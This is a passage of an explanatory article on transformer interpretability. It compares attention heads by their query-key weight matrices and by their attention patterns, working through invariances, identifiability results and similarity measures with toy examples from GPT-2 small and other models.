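# Comparing attention heads by their query-key circuits and by their attention patterns

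## What do a head's query-key circuit and its attention pattern each describe?

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current large language models. Its characteristic part is the attention head, which moves information from one position in a text to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use often, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Researchers commonly describe a head in one of two ways. They can study its query-key (QK) circuit, the weights that determine which positions the head attends to, or they can run the model on some text and record its attention pattern, which shows the positions it attended to in that text. Two heads can be similar by one description and dissimilar by the other.

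Researchers compare heads partly to classify them. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) sorted 26 heads of GPT-2 small into seven classes by what they do. Comparison also shows whether a mechanism from one training run appears in another, which *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) examines. It can also identify heads that do the same work and are therefore candidates for merging or removal. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) cites earlier work in which pruning many heads reduced performance only slightly.

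### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. Each token has a learned vector of d numbers, called its embedding, and these vectors form the columns of the embedding matrix W_E. At each position in the text, the model starts with the token's embedding, and every layer then adds to it. This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own, and layers pass information to later layers by adding to it.

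A typical layer consists of a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and each have their own weights, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts each final vector into one number (a logit) per vocabulary token, and the model predicts the next token from these logits.

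### From vectors to scores

The column vector x_i, of length d, is the residual stream at position i, after the rescaling that most models apply just before the vector enters a head. The head has a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, both of size d_h by d, where the head dimension d_h is much smaller than d. Most of the small models that Elhage and colleagues trained had d_h = 64 and 12 heads per layer, so d = 768.

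Position i gets a query, q_i = W_Q x_i, and position j gets a key, k_j = W_K x_j. The attention score of i for j is their dot product divided by the square root of d_h:

s_ij = q_i^T k_j / √d_h = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) / √d_h = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j / √d_h = x_i^T W_QK x_j / √d_h

The divisor keeps scores at a manageable size. If the entries of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_h, so with d_h = 64 a typical value is around 8 or −8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that values this large would make the gradients of the next step, the softmax, extremely small.

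The last form of the equation replaces the separate queries and keys with one d-by-d matrix, W_QK = W_Q^T W_K, with a residual-stream vector on each side. The entry in row a and column b is the weight in the score on the product of coordinate a at the query position and coordinate b at the key position. The matrix need not be symmetric, so the score can be high when i is the query and j is the key but low when they are swapped. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) points out that the matrix also has rank at most d_h. With the sizes above, W_QK has 589,824 entries but is computed from only 98,304 weights, and at least 704 of the 768 dimensions on the query side have no effect on any score. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) compares heads by the product of W_Q and W_K, not by the two factors, because different pairs of factors can have the same product.

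### From scores to a pattern

A model that learns to predict the next token must not see it in advance. Vaswani and colleagues therefore replace the score s_ij with minus infinity whenever j comes after i. This is the causal mask. The softmax then exponentiates the scores that remain in each row and divides by their total:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (sum of exp(s_ik) over all k ≤ i)

The masked scores become exp(−∞) = 0. The resulting matrix A is the attention pattern. Row i contains the attention weights of position i, which are nonnegative and sum to 1.

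A toy head with d = 2 and d_h = 1 is enough to see the whole calculation. Let W_Q = (1, 0) and W_K = (0, 1). The score is then the first coordinate of the query position times the second coordinate of the key position, and √d_h = 1. Take a text whose first three vectors are x_1 = (0, 2), x_2 = (0, 1) and x_3 = (1, 0). From the third position the scores are (2, 1, 0). Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, with a total of 11.107, so the weights are about (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). A fourth token would make no difference to this row, because the mask removes it. The full pattern is:

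| Attention from | to token 1 | to token 2 | to token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| token 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| token 3 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

The first row would be the same for any head, since the first token can attend only to itself. The second row's weights are equal because the first coordinate of x_2 is zero, which makes both of its scores zero.

### Where a head looks and what it writes

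So far the head has moved nothing. To do that it uses two more matrices, a value matrix W_V and an output matrix W_O. The head multiplies each x_j by W_V, averages the results with the weights in row i of the pattern, multiplies by W_O, and adds the outcome to the residual stream at position i. Altogether it adds

sum over j of A_ij W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a head's computation separates cleanly into two parts. The attention pattern A only mixes information across positions, while W_OV acts on the vector at each position in the same way, wherever that position is. They call the part of the head that produces A the QK circuit, and the part that determines what the head writes once it attends to a token the output-value (OV) circuit. To justify treating the two separately, they imagine running a model made only of attention layers once, saving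 every pattern, and then running it again with those patterns held fixed. If one ignores normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so all of the nonlinearity was in the patterns.

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". Several late heads attend from the last token to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two others attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to. One cannot expect to tell these heads apart by comparing their attention patterns or QK circuits, because the difference is in their OV circuits.

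### The token-to-token table

W_QK is hard to read directly, because the individual coordinates of the residual stream usually have no meaning of their own. In the first layer there is a way round this. If one leaves position aside, the vector that a first-layer head reads is just a token's embedding, so one can multiply W_E onto both sides:

W_E^T W_QK W_E

This matrix has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for query token a and key token b is their score before division by √d_h. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues mostly searched for the largest ones. In their one-layer models, they found that many heads attend back to tokens that could plausibly come next, and that the OV circuit then makes those tokens more likely. They warned that entries in different rows are not directly comparable, because the softmax works on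 each query separately, and they saw no obviously right way to normalise them.

The table leaves out position. In the original transformer each x_i is the sum of a token embedding e_i and a position vector p_i, and the score (again before division) expands into four terms:

e_i^T W_QK e_j + e_i^T W_QK p_j + p_i^T W_QK e_j + p_i^T W_QK p_j

Only the first of these terms appears in the token-to-token table. The last lets a head favour a certain distance regardless of the tokens. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) proves that, with one dimension added to the space, the extra terms fit into a single bilinear form for each pair of positions. Elhage and colleagues similarly absorb biases by adding a coordinate that always equals one. Many newer models instead use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles set by their positions. The matrix between x_i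 and x_j then varies with the distance between their positions, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) writes a separate QK matrix for each offset.

A more serious problem arises deeper in the model. By the second layer, the vector at a position contains information that first-layer heads have moved there from other positions, along with the output of the first MLP. The score between two positions can then depend on tokens at neither of them, which a table with one token per row and one per column cannot represent. *Copy Suppression* (2023) addresses this problem for head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (counting from zero), which attends to earlier occurrences of a token that the model is about to predict. The researchers replaced the plain embeddings with vectors closer to what such a late head receives. On the query side they used a token's unembedding vector, which stands for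 a confident prediction of that token, and on the key side they used the output of the first MLP for a token. In the resulting table, the diagonal entry was the largest in its row for 95.72% of tokens, as their account of the head predicted, but they cautioned that this idealised setup does not fully capture how the head works. Later work by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explains attention patterns through interactions between features, which are interpretable components of the model's internal vectors, rather than between whole tokens.

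### A rule and its result on one text

W_QK is a rule that assigns a score to every possible pair of vectors, including vectors that no text produces, and one can write it down without running the model. An attention pattern is the result of applying that rule to one text, followed by the mask and the softmax. For a text of n tokens, the pattern consists of n(n + 1)/2 weights, and a different text gives a different set of weights.

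In the toy example, suppose a different token is in the second position, with the vector (0, 2) instead of (0, 1), and the head's weights are unchanged. The scores from the third position are now (2, 2, 0), and the attention weights are about (0.468, 0.468, 0.063). Token 1's attention weight drops from 0.665 to 0.468, although its score is still 2, because the token in the second position now has a higher score than the one it replaced.

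A head's attention pattern can change even when the text and the head's weights stay the same, because the head reads vectors that earlier layers have written. Wang and colleagues showed this on the "Mary and John" sentences. They replaced what four heads in layers 7 and 8 contribute to the queries of the later name-copying heads with values from a sentence about other people. The later heads' QK matrices were unchanged, but these heads attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

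### Three kinds of head

Some heads have attention patterns so regular that researchers have named them. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) uses the example "Mr. Dursley, Mrs. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", which shows the most common ones well because the paper's tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley".

A **previous-token head** attends from each token to the one before it. In a plot of its attention pattern, this appears as a line just below the main diagonal.

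A **duplicate-token head** attends from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token, such as from the second "D" to the first. Wang and colleagues identified two in GPT-2 small from their attention patterns and checked them on sequences of random tokens. They wrote that they had no time to check whether the QK matrix, applied to the token embeddings, detects repeats.

An **induction head** attends from a token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence, for example from the second "D" to the first "urs". It then raises the logit of that following token, so the model can continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. When there was no earlier occurrence, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attended to the first token of the text, which is now called an attention sink.

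The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer. Suppose token a is followed by token b, and a appears again later. A previous-token head copies information about a into the residual stream at b, so the induction head's key at b contains information that the query at the second a can match. If e_a is the embedding of a, the relevant part of the score is e_a^T W_QK W_OV e_a, where W_QK belongs to the induction head and W_OV to the previous-token head. The plain table W_E^T W_QK W_E for the induction head lacks this term, so studying that table alone can miss what the head does.

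Elhage and colleagues could trace all this in the weights of a two-layer model without MLPs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) judged this analysis much more complicated for large models, and in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* they defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one, and its output must raise the logits of the tokens it attends to. The first condition concerns the attention pattern and the second concerns the OV circuit, so a head can qualify whatever its QK matrix looks like.

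## When do two heads have the same query-key circuit?

Two heads have the same query-key circuit, by a strict standard, if they would produce the same attention pattern on any sequence of input vectors. They can meet this standard even if all their stored weights differ. Multiplying W_Q and W_K together removes some of the differences, and the softmax removes others that remain. Which differences disappear depends on the model's biases, normalisation and position encoding.

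### Different factors, the same matrix

Take any invertible d_h by d_h matrix G. Replace W_K with G W_K, and W_Q with G^(-T) W_Q, where G^(-T) is the transpose of G's inverse. The new QK matrix is

(G^(-T) W_Q)^T (G W_K) = W_Q^T G^(-1) G W_K = W_Q^T W_K

so every score stays the same. G might rotate queries and keys together, or stretch the keys along some axis while the queries shrink along it. Since G has d_h² entries, d_h² of the degrees of freedom in the two factors carry no meaning. With d = 768 and d_h = 64, that is 4,096 out of 98,304, or about 4%. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, points out that this fraction is 1/(2H) when H heads divide the residual dimension evenly among them, so it falls as the number of heads rises. The converse also holds: if two heads have the same W_QK and it has rank d_h, some G turns the factors of one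 into the factors of the other.

Four per cent is enough to make a comparison of raw weights misleading. *Multi-Head Attention* gives the example of two heads whose query and key matrices differ only by a common rotation. In two dimensions, let the first head have W_Q = W_K = I, the identity matrix, and let the second have W_Q = W_K = R, a quarter turn with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Written as lists of four numbers, the two query matrices are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 1, 0), so their cosine similarity is zero, as is that of the key matrices. But R^T R = I, so both heads have the same W_QK and give identical scores.

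*Multi-Head Attention* also mistakenly states that the query matrices of two such heads can have orthogonal column spaces (row spaces in the notation used here). Multiplying W_Q by an invertible matrix changes its rows but not the subspace they span. A measure that compares only these subspaces therefore gives the same result for every G, unlike one that compares the entries of W_Q.

Training can move the factors along these meaningless directions. Morrow trained small character-level models on Shakespeare and measured how much of each update fell along them. The share was close to zero with plain gradient descent, as the theory predicts, but much larger with AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models. Morrow also reset each head's factors every 200 steps to a balanced pair with the same product, and the loss was about the same as without the resets.

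### Adding a constant to a row of scores

In the toy example, the third position had scores (2, 1, 0) and attention weights of about (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). Scores of (7, 6, 5) give exactly the same weights, because each exponential and their total are both e^5 times larger, so the factor cancels. Adding the same amount to every entry in a row of the score matrix therefore leaves the pattern unchanged, and the amount can differ between rows.

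A pattern therefore contains information only about differences between scores in the same row:

log(A_ij / A_ik) = s_ij − s_ik = x_i^T W_QK (x_j − x_k) / √d_h

If the input vectors can be anything, these differences determine W_QK. When x_k is the zero vector, s_ik is zero, and each choice of coordinate vectors for x_i and x_j gives one entry of the matrix. This takes only three tokens, so two heads without biases or rotary encoding that agree on every three-token input have the same W_QK.

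Biases complicate this. Many models, including GPT-2, compute q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q and k_j = W_K x_j + b_K, with learned bias vectors b_Q and b_K. The dot product then has four terms:

q_i^T k_j = x_i^T W_QK x_j + b_Q^T W_K x_j + x_i^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T b_K

The last two terms are the same for every j, so they cancel in the softmax. They are the only terms that contain the key bias, so the key bias has no effect on the pattern. In the toy head, a key bias of 5 turns the scores (2, 1, 0) into (7, 6, 5), which give the same pattern. In Morrow's training runs, the gradient of the key bias was numerically zero under every optimiser, as expected.

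The query bias affects the attention pattern because its term b_Q^T W_K x_j raises the scores of certain keys whatever the query is. In the toy head, a query bias of 1 changes the third position's scores to (4, 2, 0) and its weights to about (0.867, 0.117, 0.016). The second position, which had split its attention equally, now gives 0.731 to the first token and 0.269 to itself. A comparison of two GPT-2 heads should therefore include the vector W_K^T b_Q as well as W_QK. This vector does not depend on the choice of G either, as long as b_Q becomes G^(-T) b_Q and b_K becomes G b_K when the weights change.

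A key bias acts like an extra coordinate that has the same value at every position. More generally, if w^T x_j is the same for every key for some direction w, then adding u w^T to W_QK doesn't change any attention pattern, whatever the vector u. This is because it adds the same amount to every score in a row.

For example, suppose each vector in the toy example has a third coordinate equal to 1. One head has W_Q = (1, 0, 0) and W_K = (0, 1, 0), and another has the same W_Q but W_K = (0, 1, 5). From the third position, their scores are (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5), and their patterns agree on every text. But the cosine similarity of their QK matrices, flattened into vectors, is only 1/√26, or about 0.20.

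In *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, Bento (2026) acknowledges that quantities computed from the QK matrix are sensitive to such shifts. He argues that weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, discourages large components that do not affect the output. This is plausible, but Bento does not measure how large these components are in trained models.

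### Folding in layer normalisation

Before each head, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by the root mean square of the result. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm, which many newer models use instead, omits the mean subtraction and usually the bias.

The gains and biases are the same for every input, so one can move them into the weights that follow. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, do this before they align two models. Let n_i be the normalised vector before the gains γ and the bias β, so that x_i = diag(γ) n_i + β. Then

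W_Q x_i + b_Q = W_Q diag(γ) n_i + (W_Q β + b_Q)

and the keys work the same way. The folded QK matrix is diag(γ) W_QK diag(γ), and it acts on n_i rather than x_i.

Folding can greatly change the similarity between two heads, even in the same layer. Suppose the gains are 1 and 0.1, and both heads have diagonal W_QK matrices, one with entries 1 and 1 and the other with entries 1 and −1. Before folding, the cosine similarity of the two matrices is zero. After folding, the diagonals are (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01), and the similarity is 0.9998. The heads differ only in the second coordinate, which the gains shrink tenfold on both the query side and the key side. Heads in different layers have different gains, so they can compute different scores even if their unfolded matrices are equal.

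The equation also shows that LayerNorm's bias becomes part of the effective query bias. A head can therefore have an effective query bias, and so prefer certain keys, even if the model has no explicit query biases.

LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so the coordinates of every n_i sum to zero, and any part of the folded matrix along the all-ones vector 1 has no effect. One can remove that part by multiplying the matrix on both sides by C = I − 11^T/d. When matching heads between models, *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) multiplies by C only on the right, which subtracts from each row of the QK matrix its mean. The paper justifies this step by the fact that adding a constant to a row does not change its softmax. But the softmax is taken over rows that correspond to positions in the text, while the rows of W_QK correspond to coordinates of the residual stream.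 Subtracting the row means is safe if the coordinates of every key vector have the same sum, as they do after LayerNorm with the gains folded in. With RMSNorm the sums can differ, and subtracting the row means can change the attention patterns.

We cannot fold the division by the root mean square into the weights, because the divisor differs from vector to vector. This does not affect the comparison of two heads in the same layer, since both read the same normalised vectors.

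### Normalised queries and keys

Some models also normalise the queries and keys themselves (QK-norm). In a common version, the head divides each query and key by its own root mean square, multiplies by learned gains, and then takes the dot product. If all the gains are 1, the score is √d_h times the cosine of the angle between q_i and k_j, so the key's length no longer affects the score.

These scores depend on the lengths of the query and the key as well as their dot product, so W_QK alone does not determine them. W_QK gives the dot product, but computing the lengths requires W_Q^T W_Q and W_K^T W_K. Doubling W_Q alone no longer changes the scores, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. However, stretching the keys and shrinking the queries by the same factor along one axis now changes the attention pattern, though it would not in an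 ordinary head.

For example, let one head have W_Q = W_K = I, and let another have W_Q = diag(1/2, 1) and W_K = diag(2, 1). Both have W_QK = I. Without QK-norm, for the query vector (1, 1), each head gives the key vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) equal attention. With QK-norm and gains of 1, the first head still does so, but the second splits its attention between them in a ratio of about 35 to 65. Rotating queries and keys together still leaves the scores unchanged if the gains are all equal, but most rotations change the scores if the gains differ.

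### One matrix for each distance

RoPE groups the d_h coordinates of queries and keys into d_h/2 pairs, called frequency planes, and rotates each plane at its own rate as the position increases. If R_i is the rotation at position i, the score before division by √d_h is (R_i q_i)^T (R_j k_j) = q_i^T R_i^T R_j k_j. The combined rotation R_i^T R_j depends only on the distance t = i − j, so call it R(t). Leaving biases aside, the QK matrices for the different distances form a family:

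W_QK(t) = W_Q^T R(t) W_K

The plain product W_Q^T W_K is the member of this family at distance 0, which the model uses only when a token attends to itself. Tran, Bui and colleagues add that even then only the symmetric part of the matrix matters, because the same vector multiplies the matrix on both sides.

Changing the factors by G turns W_QK(t) into W_Q^T G^(-1) R(t) G W_K. This equals the original for every t if G commutes with all the rotations, which limits G to a rotation and a rescaling within each frequency plane. That leaves two free numbers per plane, so a head with d_h = 64 has 64 degrees of freedom that don't affect the circuit, compared with 4,096 without the rotations. Tran, Bui and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other changes to the queries and keys preserve the circuit. They also show that the original transformer's position vectors do not reduce the freedom,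 because they only shift the input. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which searches for rotations that make a model's weights easier to compress, does not use the rotations within the frequency planes because they have too few parameters to help.

Two heads can therefore match at distance 0 and differ at every other distance. With the usual settings and d_h = 64, the fastest plane turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 0.00013. Suppose heads A and B both give a high score when the query and key tokens share a certain feature, but A's factors place the feature in the slowest plane and B's place it in the fastest. Reordering the rows of W_Q and W_K in the same way turns A's factors into B's, so the two heads have the same product W_Q^T W_K and can't be told apart by comparing that product alone. If a match contributes 1 to the score at distance 0, then at distance 3 it contributes 1.00 in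 head A but cos(3) = −0.99 in head B. At distance 1,000, it still contributes 0.99 in head A.

Comparing whole families does not require a separate comparison for every distance. If φ_p is the rate at which plane p turns, then

W_QK(t) = sum over p of [cos(φ_p t) A_p + sin(φ_p t) B_p]

where A_p is the plane's contribution to the plain product, and B_p is its contribution when one first gives the key a quarter turn within the plane. Because the rates are all different, two heads have the same family exactly when they have the same A_p and B_p for every plane. Bento splits the family differently, into W_QK(0) and a remainder that varies with distance, and uses the relative size of the remainder as a measure of how strongly a head can respond to position.

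RoPE also changes the effect of the key bias. Models that have one normally add it before the rotation, so the terms that cancel without RoPE become x_i^T W_Q^T R(t) b_K and b_Q^T R(t) b_K. Both vary with j through the distance, and the second favours certain distances whatever the tokens are. In an extreme case, W_Q = W_K = 0, b_Q = b_K = (2, 0), and there is a single plane that turns by 90 degrees per token. The dot products at distances 0, 1 and 2 are then 4, 0 and −4, so the third token gives about 94% of its attention to itself. Without RoPE, the same head would spread its attention evenly. For the same reason, changing the QK matrices along a direction in which all key inputs have the same component can now alter the attention pattern, unless that component is zero, as it is for LayerNorm's all-ones direction.

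### Shared keys

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, which saves memory when the model generates text. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) describes ordinary attention as the case with one head per group and multi-query attention as the case with all heads in one group. Llama-2-70B, a Meta model with d_h = 128, has 64 query heads per layer in 8 groups.

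Heads that share a key matrix must also share G. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) and *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) both make this point for simple rescaling, where doubling the shared keys requires halving the queries of every head in the group. By Morrow's formulas, a layer of Llama-2-70B's size would have 1,048,576 meaningless query-key parameters if each head had its own keys and no RoPE. Sharing keys reduces the number to 131,072, and adding RoPE reduces it to 1,024.

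If two heads in a group share a key matrix of rank d_h, they have the same QK circuit exactly when they have the same W_Q (and the same query bias, if there is one), so one can check for this directly on the stored weights. The similarity between two different query matrices is still an unreliable measure of how similar the circuits are, because G can stretch some axes of both matrices and so change the angle between them.

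Sharing key matrices makes similar heads harder to count. Every head in a group reads its keys from the same subspace of at most 128 dimensions, so a measure of key-side overlap will be at its maximum for any two of them, even before training. In a layer of 64 heads with 8 groups of 8, 224 of the 2,016 pairs (11%) share a key matrix by design. A count of similar pairs across the whole layer therefore includes some that are similar because of the architecture, not because of what the heads learned. It is better to report pairs within groups and pairs between groups separately.

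### Recovering QK matrices from a layer's outputs

A single head's patterns determine its W_QK if one can choose any input. A layer's output is harder to interpret because it is a sum over heads, and different sets of heads might conceivably add up to the same function. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024) proves that this does not happen for attention without biases or RoPE, provided that d_h is at most d, every QK and OV matrix has the full rank its factors allow, and no two heads in the same layer have the same QK matrix. Under these conditions, two layers that give the same output for every input of every length have the same QK and OV matrices, up to the order of the heads.

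The researchers justify these conditions by noting that randomly initialised weights satisfy them. Trained weights very likely do too, since two matrices are unlikely to be exactly equal. But distinctness is a weak condition, because two almost identical heads satisfy it just as well as two heads that have nothing in common.

When two heads in a layer have the same QK matrix, they always have the same pattern, and the output depends only on the sum of their OV matrices. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, merge such heads into one and drop the merged head if its contributions cancel. They observe only one number, computed from the layer's output at the last token, and prove that if two layers agree on this number for every three-token input, they have the same merged heads. A causal mask doesn't affect this result, because the last token can attend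 to every token with or without one.

Their method for recovering the heads shows why different matrices leave different traces. Choose vectors q and u and a number a. Feed the layer one token with the vector q + au, followed by m copies of q, and subtract the output for q alone. Each head then contributes

c r / (m + r), where r = exp(a q^T W_QK u / √d_h)

and c depends on what the head writes. As a function of m, the sum over heads has a pole at −r for each head. For almost every choice of q and u, heads with different QK matrices have different values of r, so one can separate their contributions by measuring the output for enough values of m. The logarithm of r then gives one number about each head's W_QK, and further inputs supply the rest. For 12 heads and d = 768, their formula gives about 28 million inputs of at most 25 tokens each.

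This assumes exact arithmetic. Small errors in the outputs can cause much larger errors in the recovered matrices, and Kim and Kim construct a two-head example showing that distinctness alone does not bound this amplification.

Tran, Bui and colleagues extend the earlier theorem to RoPE. They require distinct families of QK matrices rather than distinct matrices at distance 0, so heads A and B in the example above count as different. Their conclusion is correspondingly stricter, since the query and key factors must agree up to a rotation and a rescaling in each frequency plane.

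All of these results concern a single attention layer, except for one extension by Kim and Kim to a single transformer layer. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) describe the question as open for deep networks with softmax attention. The best result they cite covers networks with one head per layer and no softmax. They add that skip connections, which carry the residual stream past each layer, make parameters harder to identify.

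The proofs also assume that the experimenter can choose any real-valued vectors as input. A head inside a language model receives only the vectors that earlier layers produce from text, and these may never vary along the directions in which two QK matrices differ. Two heads with different matrices would then have the same attention patterns on every text, so no experiment using only text could tell their query-key circuits apart.

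## How is the similarity of two query-key circuits measured?

Two trained heads almost never have exactly the same query-key circuit, so comparing them means measuring how similar their circuits are. Researchers use several measures, and for some pairs of heads one measure is at its maximum while another is zero.

All of these measures depend on how one prepares the weights. The formulas below assume that the normalisation gains are folded in and, for models with LayerNorm, that the all-ones direction is removed. If a head has an effective query bias b_Q, one can add b_Q^T W_K to W_QK as an extra row, as if every query vector had an extra coordinate fixed at 1. The other coordinates have a root mean square of 1 after normalisation, so the extra row is on a comparable scale.

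### Cosine similarity of the stored weights

The simplest measure treats W_Q1 and W_Q2, the query matrices of the two heads, as long lists of numbers:

cos(W_Q1, W_Q2) = tr(W_Q1^T W_Q2) / (‖W_Q1‖_F ‖W_Q2‖_F)

The trace here equals the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and the Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The same method applies to the key matrices.

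As the quarter-turn example showed, this measure can change when the circuit does not. Negating both W_Q and W_K also leaves W_QK the same, but the cosine between the old and new weights is −1 for each matrix. Two heads with the same W_Q and opposite W_K have cosines of 1 and −1, which average to zero, although one head's scores are exactly the negative of the other's. Raw cosines are informative mainly for comparing two checkpoints of one head a few training steps apart, when W_Q and W_K have had little time to drift.

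### Frobenius cosine of the QK matrices

Applying the same formula to the product avoids this problem:

cos_F = tr(W_QK1^T W_QK2) / (‖W_QK1‖_F ‖W_QK2‖_F)

One need not build the d by d matrices to compute it. Substituting W_QK = W_Q^T W_K and moving the first factor of the trace to the end gives

tr(W_QK1^T W_QK2) = tr(W_K1^T W_Q1 W_Q2^T W_K2) = tr((W_Q1 W_Q2^T)(W_K2 W_K1^T))

Both brackets are d_h by d_h matrices. The norms follow from applying the same formula to a head and itself. The saving is mostly in memory. With d = 8,192 and d_h = 128, each QK matrix has 67 million entries and each bracket has 16,384.

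The Frobenius cosine, cos_F, also equals the correlation between the two heads' scores when query and key vectors are drawn independently, with mean zero and no preferred direction. Real residual-stream vectors do have preferred directions, so the correlation on text can be quite different.

The formula divides by the norms, so its result does not depend on the overall size of the scores. Doubling the toy head's W_QK raises its largest attention weight from 0.665 to 0.867, but the cosine between the old and new matrices is 1. The ratio of the norms is therefore worth reporting alongside the cosine.

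A few strong directions can also dominate the result. The singular value decomposition writes W_QK as a sum of d_h terms σ_a u_a v_a^T, where u_a is a direction on the query side, v_a is the key direction paired with it, and the singular value σ_a is the strength of the pairing. If the second head has singular values τ_b and directions u'_b and v'_b, then

tr(W_QK1^T W_QK2) = sum over a and b of σ_a τ_b (u_a · u'_b)(v_a · v'_b)

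A term is large only if the query directions match, the key directions match, and both singular values are large. Suppose two heads each have one singular value of 10 and 63 singular values of 1. If they share the strongest pair of directions and are otherwise orthogonal, their Frobenius cosine is 100/163, or 0.61, although they share only one of 64 pairs of directions. Setting all the singular values to 1 first would reduce the cosine to 1/64, but it would give directions that barely affect the scores the same weight as the strongest ones.

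### Projection kernel of the query and key subspaces

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* takes the unweighted approach further by keeping only the subspaces from which a head reads. These are the d_h-dimensional subspaces spanned by the rows of W_Q for queries and the rows of W_K for keys.

Principal angles describe how two such subspaces lie relative to each other. To find the first, choose one unit vector from each subspace so that the angle between them is as small as possible. To find the next, do the same using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, and continue until there are d_h angles. The projection kernel (PK) is the sum of their squared cosines:

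PK = sum over i of cos² θ_i = ‖U_1^T U_2‖_F²

The columns of U_1 and U_2 are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces. PK is 0 when the subspaces are perpendicular and d_h when they are identical. If coordinate axes span each subspace, PK is the number of axes they share. Comparing two heads takes two PK values, one for the query subspaces and one for the key subspaces.

Unrelated subspaces still overlap a little. Let one be the first 64 coordinate axes of a 768-dimensional space, and choose the other at random. PK is then the sum of 64 × 64 squared entries of the second basis. Each basis vector has length 1 and 768 entries, so a squared entry is 1/768 on average. The expected PK is therefore 64²/768, or about 5.3 out of 64, and in general it is d_h²/d. The paper also derives the variance:

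2 d_h² (d − d_h)² / (d² (d − 1)(d + 2))

For GPT-2 small this gives a standard deviation of only 0.11. A normal distribution with this mean and variance closely fitted 100,000 simulated pairs of subspaces.

Unlike the Frobenius cosine, PK is unaffected by a few large singular values. The two heads above, which share one strong pair of directions and nothing else, have a PK of 1 out of 64 on each side. The drawback is that a direction with almost no influence on the scores counts as much as the most important one.

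PK also ignores how a head pairs query features with key features. Let e1 and e2 be perpendicular unit vectors, with e1 standing for names and e2 for numbers, and take two heads with d_h = 2:

W_QK1 = e1 e1^T + e2 e2^T

W_QK2 = e1 e2^T + e2 e1^T

The first head matches names with names and numbers with numbers, while the second matches names with numbers and numbers with names. Both heads' query and key subspaces are the plane spanned by e1 and e2, so PK is 2 out of 2 for both queries and keys. The Frobenius cosine of the two matrices is 0 because their nonzero entries are in different places. In a text of one number followed by one name, the name gives 67% of its attention to itself in the first head and 33% in the second.

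### Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) and Procrustes similarity are standard tools for comparing two networks' activations on the same inputs. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* applies both to weights, as baselines for PK. For CKA, each head gets the d_h by d_h matrix

K = C W_Q W_Q^T C, where C = I − 11^T/d_h

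and the similarity is the Frobenius cosine of K_1 and K_2. Procrustes similarity looks for the rotation or reflection Φ of the residual stream that brings one head's query weights closest to the other's:

1 − (minimum over Φ of ‖Φ W_Q1^T − W_Q2^T‖_F²) / (‖W_Q1‖_F² + ‖W_Q2‖_F²)

Both range from 0 to 1, and both work the same way for keys.

Neither CKA nor Procrustes similarity is suitable for comparing QK circuits in this form. Both ignore which directions of the residual stream a head reads. CKA uses W_Q W_Q^T, whose entries are dot products between the rows of W_Q and stay the same when all the rows rotate together, while Procrustes similarity explicitly rotates one head's rows to match the other's. If one head's query rows are e1 and e2 and another's are e3 and e4, the heads read no common direction, but both measures equal 1. Both measures also depend on the order of the head's internal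 coordinates, which has no effect on an ordinary head. For W_Q = diag(2, 1), swapping the two rows lowers the Procrustes similarity from 1 to 0.8.

This probably explains why the values are so high. Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small and across their query, key, value and output weights, linear CKA averaged 0.81 and Procrustes similarity averaged 0.88.

Both measures have versions that suit the purpose better. For CKA, one can use

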